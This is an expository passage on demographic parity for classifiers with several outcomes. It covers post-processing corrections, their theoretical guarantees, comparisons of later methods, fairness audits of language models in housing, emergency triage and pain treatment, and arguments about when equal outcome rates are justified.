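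The maximum gives Ĥ sharp corners, which many optimisation methods handle badly. Denis and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of the scores, where each score a has a weight proportional to exp(a/c) and c is 0.005. If the two best scores are 0.160 and 0.155, their weights are 73% and 27%, and the smoothed maximum is 0.1587. If the second score is only 0.100, its weight is practically zero. This average is smooth but not always convex, so a solver could stop at a solution that is only locally best. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using c ln Σ_k exp(a_k/c), which is both smooth and convex.

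To decide a new case, the office computes the applicant's probabilities, adds noise, applies the corrections for the applicant's group and chooses the class with the highest score.

### Why the data must be split

Many data sets have a label for every record. For these, Denis and colleagues set some records aside, ignore their labels, and fit the corrections on them. This leaves fewer records for training, but corrections fitted on the training records can fail to make the classifier fair.

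The reason is that a model's predictions are usually more certain for people in its training data. In a standard random forest, each tree learns from a random draw that includes about 63% of these people, and a fully grown tree gives the right answer for everyone in its draw. If the trees whose draws left out a training applicant are right 40% of the time, the forest gives that applicant's true class an average probability of 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.40 = 0.78, compared with 0.40 for a new applicant. Changing the training applicants' decisions therefore takes large corrections. New applicants' probabilities lie closer together, so the same corrections change far more of their decisions and can open a gap in the opposite direction.

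Denis and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with 30 repetitions. In one version, they trained a forest on 60% of the records, fitted the corrections on another 20% and tested the result on the rest. In the other, they used the same 80% for both training and fitting. Without the split, the corrected classifier could have a larger gap than the uncorrected forest. They attribute this to overfitting and report that the split matters for accuracy too.

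### The guarantees

Denis and colleagues prove that, on average over random samples,

E[U(ĝ)] ≤ ε + C/√N

where ĝ is the fitted classifier and N is the number of unlabelled people. The constant C depends only on the number of classes and the smaller group's share of the population. Having four times as many unlabelled people halves the possible excess over ε.

The bound holds for any probability model, even a useless one, because the office can count how many people in each group would receive each class, and correct those rates, without knowing which decisions are right.

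Accuracy has a separate bound, which depends mainly on how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones. If the estimates approach the true probabilities as the labelled data grow, and the noise shrinks, the error rate approaches the lowest possible for an ε-fair classifier, but this can be very slow. If we assume only that the true probabilities change gradually with the features, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of labelled people and d is the number of features. With 20 features, halving the bound would take about 4 million (2²²) times as many people. If few people are close to a tie between two classes, the factor falls to roughly 2,000 (2¹¹). These are worst cases, and a model that suits the problem can learn much faster.

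A bound on the average says little about an office's one sample, so Denis and colleagues also give a bound that holds with high probability. For a small number δ, let

C_δ = 4K √(2 ln(4K/δ))

and let N_min be the number of unlabelled people in the smaller group. With probability at least 1 − (K + 2)δ, one of two things happens. Either the fitted classifier's largest gap is within C_δ/√N_min of ε, or the uncorrected model was already comfortably within the limit and stays as it was.

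This margin is extremely conservative. With four outcomes and δ = 0.01, C_δ is 16 × √(2 ln 1600), or about 61.5. A margin of 0.05 therefore requires (61.5 / 0.05)² people in the smaller group, or about 1.5 million.

| Outcomes (δ = 0.01) | Probability that the bound holds | Margin with 10,000 people in the smaller group | People needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 0.29 | 342,000 |
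| 4 | 94% | 0.61 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 88% | 1.63 | 10.6 million |

No gap can exceed 1, so the margin of 1.63 in the last row gives no guarantee. The theorem also requires ε to be larger than √2 times the expected margin. An office with four outcomes and a tolerance of 0.05 would need to expect about 3 million people in the smaller group for the theorem to apply.

Actual errors are much smaller than the theorem's margin. When a correction is needed, the method brings the largest gap in the unlabelled sample to about ε, so the true gap differs from ε by roughly the sampling error of a class gap. With four equally common outcomes and 10,000 people per group, the standard error is 0.006, a hundredth of that margin. The theorem is loose because it covers every population and every model. It is useful for showing that the excess shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample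 size, but not for deciding how many records an office should collect.

Because the sampling error can go in either direction, an office that sets ε to 0.05 should expect a true gap above 0.05 about half the time, and more often if several classes are at the limit. In the example with 10,000 people per group, fitting the corrections for a gap of 0.035 instead of 0.05 would leave each class a margin of 2.5 standard errors.

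Xian and colleagues prove a bound for their own method whose main term, leaving out logarithms, is proportional to √(K/N_min) rather than K/√N_min. The number of people needed for a given margin therefore grows in proportion to the number of outcomes rather than to its square. They don't specify the constant, so an office can't convert this bound into a sample size either.

### The original experiments

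Denis and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data sets of 5,000 people with 20 features and six equally common classes. In three of the classes, 75% of the people belonged to one group, and in the other three, 75% belonged to the other. A classifier that placed everyone correctly would assign each class to 25% of one group and 8.3% of the other. The largest class gap would be 0.167 and the total variation distance 0.50.

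They corrected a random forest with tolerances of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The measured gaps followed the tolerance closely, and accuracy fell as the tolerance became stricter. At 0.15, the corrected classifier hardly differed from the original forest, whose gap was already about that size. They also varied the 75% share between 50% and 99%, and the correction had the largest effect at 90% and 99%. They had only 1,000 unlabelled people for fitting the corrections. With 500 of them in the smaller group and δ = 0.01, the high-probability theorem would allow a margin of 4.2, so the method worked far better than the theorem guarantees.

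The tests on real data were also repeated 30 times. One data set contains 1,885 people's answers about their personality and drug use. The task was to predict cannabis use in four classes, from "never used" to "used in the past day", and the groups were people with and without a college degree. The other data set describes 1,994 US communities. Denis and colleagues divided them into five equal-sized classes by their rate of violent crime and based the groups on ethnicity. Each "person" in the formula is here a community, so the gap measures a difference in predictions about places rather than in the treatment of individuals.

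Denis and colleagues corrected logistic regression models and two kinds of model that combine many decision trees, random forests and LightGBM. They compared their method with three others. FairProjection, by Alghamdi and colleagues, adjusts the probabilities of a trained model. It was the only other post-processing method Denis and colleagues knew of that handles more than two outcomes and works with any kind of model. The other two methods act during training, and they compared these only on two-outcome versions of the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues' method, available in the Fairlearn software, trains a model under fairness constraints. The adversarial method of Brian Hu Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell uses one model to make the predictions and a second that is trained to predict each person's group from them.

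| Compared with | Outcomes | Gap under Denis and colleagues' method | Accuracy under Denis and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 2 | Similar | Similar, but higher with random forests |
| Adversarial method | 2 | Smaller | Higher |
| FairProjection | 2 | Smaller when the target is exact parity | Similar at tolerances of 0.1 or more |
| FairProjection | 4 and 5 | Smaller | Similar |

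The two methods that act during training also took much longer to run. In the tests with four and five outcomes, the gap was close to the chosen tolerance for all three kinds of model.

Few methods could handle several outcomes when these results were produced, and the data sets are small. If a fifth of the drug survey served as the test set, it would contain 377 people. With equal groups and equally common outcomes, even an exactly fair classifier would then have an average measured gap of about 0.06. The scoring also favoured Denis and colleagues' method over FairProjection, because the score was the largest class gap, which their method limits directly. FairProjection instead limits each group's deviation from the overall rate as a proportion of that rate. However, Denis and colleagues trained their models on only part of the labelled data, while the competing methods had all of it.

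### Later methods

Researchers have since tested related methods on larger data sets, but the methods limit different gaps.

| Work | Gap that the method limits | Outcomes in the experiments | Uses the person's group at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denis and colleagues | Between two groups, largest over classes | 2, 4, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Xian and colleagues | Between any two groups, largest over classes | 2, 5 and 28 | Yes |
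| Zhang and colleagues | Between a group and the overall rate, largest over classes | 2, 4 and 5 | No |
| *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* | Between two groups, for a yes-or-no label | 2 | Yes |

Xian and colleagues use a linear program, which finds the best solution under a set of linear conditions. It divides each person in a sample among the classes in fractions, minimising the expected errors while keeping the gap between any two groups' rates within the tolerance. A second step turns these fractions into a rule for new people. The rule adds a constant to each class's probability, with different constants for each group, and picks the class with the highest total. Denis and colleagues' rule has the same form, so the two methods differ mainly in how they calculate the constants.

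Xian and colleagues corrected logistic regressions on four data sets, using ten random splits of each. They used the Adult census data, the communities data (this time with four groups), and Ding and colleagues' newer census data, which covers 1.66 million people. They also used 393,423 online biographies, from which the model predicted one of 28 occupations. They timed both their method and FairProjection at the strictest tolerance.

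| Data set | Groups | Classes | People or communities in the sample | Xian and colleagues, one processor core | FairProjection, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 2 | 17,095 | 0.43 s | 15 s |
| Newer census data, by sex | 2 | 2 | 116,515 | 2.56 s | 33 s |
| Newer census data, by race | 5 | 5 | 116,515 | 109 s | 38 s |
| Biographies | 2 | 28 | 137,698 | 797 s | 99 s |
| Communities | 4 | 5 | 698 | 0.38 s | 13 s |

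Their method reached smaller gaps than FairProjection and lost less accuracy for a given gap, most clearly on the tasks with several classes. With enough data, the measured gap almost exactly matched the tolerance. But some gap remained when they required exact parity, especially with many groups and classes. They suspect that the samples were too small, since the error depends on the size of the smallest group.

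The biographies took the longest because the linear program has about 3.9 million variables, one for each combination of person and class. Denis and colleagues' method fits only two penalties per class, or 56 in all. The loosest tolerance Xian and colleagues tried on the biographies was 0.08. This is less strict than it sounds, because with 28 outcomes a largest gap of 0.08 allows a total variation distance as high as 1, the maximum.

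Zhang and colleagues' method, OptFair, has two versions, and neither requires an applicant's group at decision time. The first alternates between training the model with higher penalties for some decisions and adjusting those penalties according to the remaining gaps. The second is a post-processing method that uses another model to estimate people's groups from their features and true class. Its fairness guarantee depends on the errors of both models, so if the models are poor, the gap can stay above the limit however large the sample is. Denis and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem because their method counts outcomes in known groups.

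Besides both sets of census data, Zhang and colleagues used the exam results of about 1.4 million Brazilian students in five grades and about 200,000 photographs of faces. For the photographs, they grouped people by age and defined four classes by whether the person was smiling and whether they had a big nose. This task tests the mathematics but does not resemble a real decision about people. They trained on 60% of each data set and compared the two versions of OptFair with seven other methods for reducing gaps. OptFair generally balanced accuracy and parity better, and the version that acts during training had the clearest advantage. Combining the two versions usually gave results between those of each alone. Zhang and colleagues left out the methods of Denis and colleagues and of Xian, Yin and Zhao because these use group membership at decision time.

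Cohen and colleagues extend the approach to classifiers that return a set of classes for each person. They limit the average size of the sets as well as the gaps, because otherwise a classifier could achieve exact parity by returning every class for everyone. One of their two methods minimizes the error rate within both limits. The other is faster and gives priority to meeting the limits. They prove that, for both methods and any population, violations of the limits shrink as the amount of data grows, but they bound the error rate only for the first method.

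*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* applies the approach to labels that combine several people's judgements, such as whether an online comment is toxic. A majority vote can enlarge a gap that every voter shares. Suppose five people vote independently, each with a 60% chance of calling a comment toxic if it mentions a certain group and a 40% chance if it does not. The majority calls 68.3% of comments that mention the group toxic and 31.7% of the others, so the gap grows from 0.20 for each voter to 0.37 for the majority.

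With five votes, the share of people who say "toxic" can take only six values, so nearly every case is tied with many others. The paper's method, FairCrowd, first fits the correction and then searches for the share of tied cases to label "yes" in each group. When many cases are tied, this is more reliable than adding noise. The smoothing in Denis and colleagues' fit is 500 times as wide as the range of their noise, so the fitted cut-off can easily miss the narrow range in which the noise separates tied cases. For more than two outcomes, the shares are cumbersome to calculate, so the FairCrowd paper recommends adding noise instead.

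The FairCrowd experiments used yes-or-no labels only. In one data set, groups of 20 people predicted whether 1,000 defendants would reoffend. Another had 5,000 online comments with a median of four labels each. FairCrowd kept the gaps close to tolerances as low as 0.01. Its F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy on the "yes" cases, was higher than that of an earlier post-processing method, especially at strict tolerances. For majority votes on the defendants, the F1 score hardly changed with the tolerance. On the comments, FairCrowd finished in less than two seconds, while a competing method that builds parity into the vote counting had not finished after 30 hours.

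### Comparing the methods

The published scores measure different gaps, so they do not show which of these methods is best. The tolerance settings are not comparable either. For two equally large groups, a setting of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.05 under Denis and colleagues' method and 0.10 under OptFair.

To choose between methods, an office can apply all the post-processing methods to the same trained model, test every method on the same people and measure the gap it has decided to limit. It should then compare the methods' accuracy at equal measured gaps rather than at equal settings. Methods that use group membership at decision time will often be more accurate in this comparison, but the office can choose one only if the law allows it to use that information.

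## Audits of language models that choose among several outcomes

An office can use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instead of training a classifier on its own records. It describes an applicant to the model and asks it to choose an outcome. Such a model is hard to correct if the vendor does not disclose a probability for each class. Measuring its largest class gap is easier, because the auditor needs only the model's answers and each applicant's group.

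### From prompts to class gaps

The auditor first fixes the answer options, because a language model can otherwise write anything. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts emergency patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. They defined the five levels in the prompt and asked for exactly one.

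The auditor can use real applicants' records, noting each person's actual group, or write versions of the same case that differ only in the group. With real records, a gap may reflect other differences between the applicants as well as the model's response to their group. Paired versions remove those differences, but they measure the gap on cases the auditor chose rather than on the people who will apply.

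A prompt can state the group or only hint at it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, stated race and sex in some prompts and gave only a name in others. They used several names per group because a single name can have an effect of its own. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, shows how large that effect can be. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed a patient's triage level in 12.0% of cases when both name and gender were swapped, and in 9.9% when only the name was replaced with another of the same gender and race.

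Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should ask it more than once. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked six models each of 448 questions 20 times. Llama 3 gave its most common answer 73% of the time on average, while the other five averaged about 97% or more.

For M cases, each in a version for group A and a version for group B, the gap for class k is

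d_k = (1/M) Σ_i [share of answers in class k for case i as A − share as B]

The score is the largest absolute value of d_k. Collecting more answers per case averages out the model's randomness, but it doesn't make up for having few cases. Part of Young and Matthews's pain study had only six cases, so even if all six differed in the same direction, their test could not give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.03, however many answers they collected per case.

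### Refusals and unreadable answers

Sometimes a model declines to answer or gives an answer that matches none of the options. Dropping these responses can hide a gap. Suppose a model sorts 100 applicants from each group into the four housing outcomes, where "refusal" still means the applicant gets no housing.

| | Refusal | Waiting list | Temporary place | Permanent place | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
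| Group A | 27 | 27 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Group B | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 40 |

If the auditor drops the missing answers, 90 people remain in group A and 60 in group B. Both groups then have rates of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, so the largest class gap is zero. If the auditor instead counts "no answer" as a fifth class, the largest gap is 0.30.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models what to do in situations such as a request for housing assistance, varying the person's nationality and mental health. Llama 3.1, a small open model, declined to answer 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a gap of 0.42 in refusal rates. The other two models never declined. An auditor who dropped Llama's refusals would compare only 2 answers about North Koreans with 27 about Americans. The gap does not directly measure how much help was withheld,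 because half of the prompts asked about declining to help.

Kashif and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". Their original search missed 20 refusals of North Korean prompts because those refusals had a curly apostrophe. Counting those 20 as answers would have cut the gap from 0.42 to 0.08.

Kashif and colleagues also scored the text of the refusals with seven tools that rate text for bias, including word lists and other language models. None detected the disparity, because each tool rates one response at a time and the disparity is a difference in refusal rates between groups. The researchers recommend that auditors report refusal rates by group alongside any bias in the answers. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) also recommends keeping refusals in the data, and its example rule flags any two groups whose refusal rates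 differ by more than 0.10.

*VISTA* (2026) audited six models that answer questions about pictures of people, and two of them would fail that rule. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models rarely refused, and none had a gap above 0.01. *VISTA* divides refusals into blank responses, general disclaimers and explicit refusals. If all three leave a person without a decision, they belong in one class, since splitting them could reduce the measured gap.

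Invalid answers need the same check even when they are few. In the pain study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 46 invalid answers out of 3,120, or 1.5%, when set to reason before answering. But the study had eight combinations of race and sex with 390 answers each, so if all 46 had concerned one combination, 12% of its answers would have been invalid. Young and Matthews excluded invalid answers from their comparisons but tested separately whether the rate of invalid answers depended on the patient's identity.

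A missing answer does not always harm the applicant. If a caseworker promptly decides every case that the model leaves open, the auditor can count the caseworker's decision. If those cases stay undecided, "no answer" counts as an outcome like the others.

### An audit of housing placement

The April 2026 audit by Lee and colleagues is the closest real counterpart to the two housing tools. It used data on 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people. The models had to predict the best housing each client reached by 2021, in four classes: still on the streets; another temporary place, such as a hospital; a shelter or transitional housing; and permanent supportive housing.

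Lee and colleagues turned each client's record into text and gave it to Llama models with 17 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Some versions had no training on this task, while others were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on clients with known outcomes. Some prompts included a summary of outreach workers' case notes, and others highlighted the most predictive detail, the client's best placement before 2019. A random forest that used only the tabular data served as a comparison.

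Lee and colleagues compared White, Black and other clients, and also men and women. For each group and class, they took the absolute gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, then calculated the mean and maximum over the classes.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17B | 33.1% | 0.025 | 0.094 |
| 17B, case notes | 47.0% | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| 17B, earlier placement | 61.5% | 0.029 | 0.093 |
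| 17B, case notes and earlier placement | 59.7% | 0.030 | 0.108 |
| 70B | 23.2% | 0.023 | 0.079 |
| 70B, case notes | 30.8% | 0.030 | 0.092 |
| Fine-tuned 70B | 70.2% | 0.027 | 0.110 |
| Fine-tuned 70B, case notes | 68.6% | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| Fine-tuned 70B, earlier placement | 69.7% | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned 70B, case notes and earlier placement | 68.6% | 0.032 | 0.140 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.034 | 0.147 |

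Choosing a model by the mean can give a different result from choosing by the maximum. The fine-tuned model with the earlier placement highlighted has the lowest mean but ranks ninth of eleven by the maximum. It fails at a tolerance of 0.10 on the maximum, while six other models pass. The random forest ranks last on both scores.

The paper defines the scores for each group but lists only one pair per model, without explaining how it combines the groups. The two numbers in a row cannot describe the same group. A group's signed gaps from the overall rate add up to zero, so the largest absolute gap is at most half the sum of the absolute gaps. With four classes, this limit is twice the mean, and every maximum in the table exceeds it. Most likely, the mean is an average over all groups and the maximum comes from the worst one, which would allow the two scores to diverge more.

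These gaps are also smaller than the differences between groups. With about four men for every woman, a gap of 0.114 between women's rate and the overall rate would mean a difference of about 0.14 between women's rate and men's.

Lee and colleagues conclude that case notes can safely add information to such predictions. The evidence for this is weak because the test set was so small that changing the prediction for one woman would change the women's rate by about 7 percentage points. The paper also doesn't give each group's rate for each class, so readers cannot tell whether a reported maximum gap is for permanent housing or for life on the streets.

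### Triage and pain treatment

In the much larger triage audit, Young and Matthews used records from a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and gave them to five models. They measured parity by the share of patients assigned to triage level 1 or 2. With the basic prompt, the gaps between women and men were all within their preset limit of 0.05, but in many pairs the two cases received different levels.

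| Model | Pairs with different levels | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Gap at level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.021 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 0.024 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.002 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.004 |

The third and fourth columns are calculated from the published totals and ratios. Nemotron rated the woman less urgent in many pairs and the man less urgent in many others, so the differences almost cancelled out. DeepSeek put women at a disadvantage more often than men. Among pairs of patients with chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 and the man in 10.

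Merging five levels into two hides any shift between levels 1 and 2 or among levels 3 to 5. Young and Matthews do not report the shares of women and men at each level, so readers can't calculate the largest class gap.

Even that gap could miss a disparity at level 1, the most urgent level. Gemini assigned only 1.6% of patients to level 1, whereas nurses had assigned 16.8%. With equal numbers of women and men, the gap at level 1 could not exceed 0.032, even if every patient at that level were a man. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1. The parity gap fell to 0.002, but the share of patients whose level matched the nurses' also fell, from 44.3% to 17.8%.

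Other triage audits report figures from which class gaps cannot be calculated. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* gives average triage levels, such as 2.58 for Black men and 2.77 for Asian men from GPT-4o. The difference of 0.19 could mean that about 19% of patients moved by one level, or that fewer than 5% moved from level 1 to level 5. Aljohani and colleagues compare models' answers to each case with and without an added phrase, such as the patient's insurance status. One model changed 16.0% of its answers, and a version fine-tuned for triage changed 5.3%. But "insured" and "uninsured" might change the same answers in the same way, leaving no gap between the two groups.

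A ratio does not determine the parity gap unless the underlying rates are also known. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an audit by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. The gap would be about 0.05 to 0.06 if the rate for other patients was 1%, but about 0.50 to 0.60 if it was 10%.

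An auditor can also use a language model to study human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes training a model to imitate triage decisions in more than 140,000 French hospital admissions and then switching the patients' sex in the records. The model was more likely to give the female version the less severe score, by 1.1% in the French data and 2.2% in US data.

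Merging outcomes loses information in one part of the pain study but not in the other. In 50 cases written by clinicians, a model could offer no opioid, a low dose or a high dose. Young and Matthews measured how often it offered any opioid and how often it chose the high dose. The signed gaps between groups in these two rates determine the gaps for all three outcomes. But in six cases of their own, Young and Matthews reduced four kinds of treatment to "strong opioid" or "anything else", which hides a change from a weak opioid to no painkiller.

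One audit tested 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of its 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This does not establish parity, because the part with six cases and four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model made a far larger difference. Depending on the configuration, the White male patient used for comparison received the high dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

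### Deciding about people and naming groups

Boufaied and colleagues describe two people from different groups to a model, for example a Black man and a White woman, and ask which of them was trying to buy drugs. The model can choose either person or "unknown". In half of the questions, the text contains no clue to the answer, so "unknown" is correct.

The parity calculation reduces the three possible answers to two classes. An answer that goes against the stereotype counts as favourable. The stereotyped answer and "unknown" both count as unfavourable, although declining to guess is very different from accusing someone.

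| | Against the stereotype | Unknown | Stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Group Y | 2 | 58 | 40 |

The favourable rate is 2% for both groups, so the reduced measure shows no gap. When all three options are counted, the largest class gap is 0.38.

The problem is most serious for questions without a clue, where five of the six models chose "unknown" at least 82% of the time. Favourable answers were so rare that differential fairness, which compares rates by their ratio, was often infinite. The weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues never exceeded 0.03, but it weights each group's gap by the group's size, so with 30 equally common groups, a gap of 0.60 from the overall rate would count as only 0.02. For Llama 3 on the race and gender questions with a clear answer, the weighted gap was 0.02, while differential fairness was 2.37, meaning one group's favourable rate was almost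 eleven times another's.

Even with all three options, these scores would not show how a model treats applicants. When a model has to name one of two people, choosing one rules out the other, so the rates depend on whom the auditor pairs together, whereas a housing tool that assesses people one at a time can give one applicant a permanent place without refusing another. Naming members of one group as thieves more often reflects a harmful stereotype, but it does not show how often the model would refuse them housing.

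The two kinds of gap can be the same if someone acts on the name the model gives. If a shop used the model to choose which of two customers to search, being named would be an outcome, and an auditor could compare how often members of each group were searched. For a housing office, the relevant test gives the model one application at a time, with the outcomes and instructions the office will use.

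## What equal outcome rates do not show

If an office tests its tool on a large sample and finds that the largest class gap is zero, it still does not know whether the right people in each group got the good outcomes, or whether the rates should have been equal.

### Equal rates for badly chosen people

As the loan example showed, a bank could replace its approved applicants from group B with people sure to default without changing its gap. Dwork and colleagues describe how an employer could choose the wrong people through ignorance. In their example, the most talented students in a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority the reverse is true. An employer that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among people with a background in economics. Because it ignores group membership, it gets the majority's best candidates and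 the minority's weaker ones, even if it hires from both groups at the same rate.

An organisation can also deliberately pick unqualified members of a group so that their failures will seem to justify rejecting the group later. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention a milder version in hiring, based only on a private communication, in which auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the strongest ones. A firm that picks minority candidates at random, without any ill will, builds up the same record of failures.

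Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a classifier with little training data on one group can unintentionally accept unqualified people from that group and qualified people from the other at equal rates. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier selects 60% of the men and 60% of the women who apply for engineering jobs. Four of every ten women are qualified, but the classifier rejects two of those four, so four of the six women it selects are unqualified.

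The usual reply is that parity can be a necessary check even if it is not sufficient. Dwork and colleagues themselves give an example of what can go wrong without it. In a population of 1,000 that includes a minority of 100, 90 people in the minority and 90 in the majority have low credit scores. A lender that offers worse loan terms to everyone with a low score treats people with similar scores alike. A hostile lender could instead show them a message designed to drive customers away. It would lose 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority while still treating similar people alike. An auditor who compared outcome rates would find a gap of 0.80.

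For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring parity between the groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group. The second condition makes it harder to deliberately pick the wrong members of a group. The proposal handles the examples above well, but it assumes that the rates ought to be equal. In the lending example, the groups' credit scores differ, so the gap is 0.80 even when the low-score offer is reasonable, and we cannot tell from the gap alone whether the lender is honest or hostile.

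### Different base rates

The bank with perfect foresight missed parity because the groups' base rates differed. With several classes, a perfect classifier's rate for each class is likewise the group's base rate:

P(g = k | S = s) = P(Y = k | S = s)

A classifier that makes no errors assigns each class at the group's base rate, so its largest class gap is the largest difference between the groups' base rates. Suppose a hospital uses scans to sort older patients into three classes of bone density, one of which is osteoporosis. Osteoporosis is more common in women, so such a classifier would place a larger share of women than men in that class.

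| True class | Normal | Low density | Osteoporosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Men | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gap (women minus men) | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

A hospital that diagnosed everyone correctly would have a largest class gap of 0.25. To reach exact parity, it would have to misdiagnose some patients. For example, of every 100 men, it could tell 10 healthy men that they had low bone density and another 15 that they had osteoporosis. Any plan would need at least 25 errors per 100 women and 100 men, because the total variation distance is 0.25 and each error lowers it by at most 0.01. Even with a tolerance of 0.05, the hospital would have to make at least 20 errors.

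Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that statistical parity can rule out a perfect predictor, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it matches what actually happens. They propose requiring equal error rates instead. Grazioso and colleagues note that clinicians don't need a model to predict an illness equally often in men and women if the illness is more common in one sex. This objection is decisive for the bone scans.

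Accuracy is a weaker reason to accept a gap when the "true" class records a past decision. Suppose 20% of each group needed a permanent home, but caseworkers gave one to 20% of group A and only 10% of group B. A model that reproduces these records perfectly has an error rate of zero and a gap of 0.10. Raising group B's rate to 20% would achieve parity and match the group's need, but the extra homes could still go to the wrong families, because equal rates don't show whom the caseworkers wrongly passed over.

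Even accurate base rates can reflect injustice. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues that when historical mistreatment explains a difference in base rates, the current rates may be a poor guide and parity may come closer to fairness. But it argues for finding out why the rates differ and building those reasons into the constraint, rather than enforcing parity blindly.

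In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) discuss a loan example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women have worse repayment records than men. They distinguish two explanations, measurement bias and life's bias. With measurement bias, lenders may have been more lenient when men paid late, so equally reliable women look worse on paper. With life's bias, women may more often be single parents and really find repayment harder. Whether life's bias is unjust depends on one's theory of justice. On some views, for example, parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nobody an injustice, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and raises test scores there.

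This suggests that parity is required exactly when groups are born with equal potential and either mismeasurement or injustice has produced the difference between them. Hertweck and colleagues reject this rule, using two imagined cases.

Suppose discrimination has forced many mothers from one group to live near chemical factories, where pollution raises the risk that a child is born with a severe disorder. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines in the child. A perfect test would select more pregnancies in that group for treatment. The difference in base rates is unjust, but equalising the treatment rates would help nobody. Either some children who needed the therapy would go without it, or some who did not need it would get migraines.

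The second case involves no injustice. Drones search for people after a flood, and each flight saves more lives in the crowded city than in the suburbs. One group lives mainly in the city, so its members are ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone needs rescue equally and that the groups should have similar prospects, although they would accept a compromise between similar prospects and the total number of lives saved. They admit that this case is less conclusive than the first. The argument is also more convincing for individuals than for groups, because a suburban resident who belongs to the mostly urban group has the same complaint. Rescuers could equalise the group rates by favouring suburban members of the other group without improving that resident's chances.

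The two cases suggest that the kind of outcome matters more than the cause of the base rates. A treatment that harms people who don't need it should go to the people who do, even where injustice caused their need. Equal rates are easier to defend for a scarce good to which everyone has the same claim.

### Equal error rates

When base rates differ, parity also conflicts with equal error rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the classifier says yes to a share t of the people who deserve a yes and to a share f of those who don't, and that both shares are the same in groups A and B. If the groups' base rates are p_A and p_B, their outcome rates are

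Group A: p_A t + (1 − p_A) f
Group B: p_B t + (1 − p_B) f

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = (p_A − p_B)(t − f)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, people who deserve a yes are no more likely to get one than people who don't, so the classifier does no better than picking people at random.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that selects mortgage applications for full review. Of 6,000 applicants with long careers, 33% would repay on time, compared with 10% of 2,000 young applicants. Each cell gives the share of experienced applicants selected, then the share of young applicants selected.

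| Classifier | Would repay | Would not repay | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal error rates | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Equal outcome rates | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

Bargh and colleagues read the last row as favouring young applicants, because a larger share of those who would not repay are accepted. The same figures would mean the opposite if the classifier selected people for fraud investigation. Honest members of one group would then be investigated more than twice as often as honest members of the other, even though the overall rates were equal.

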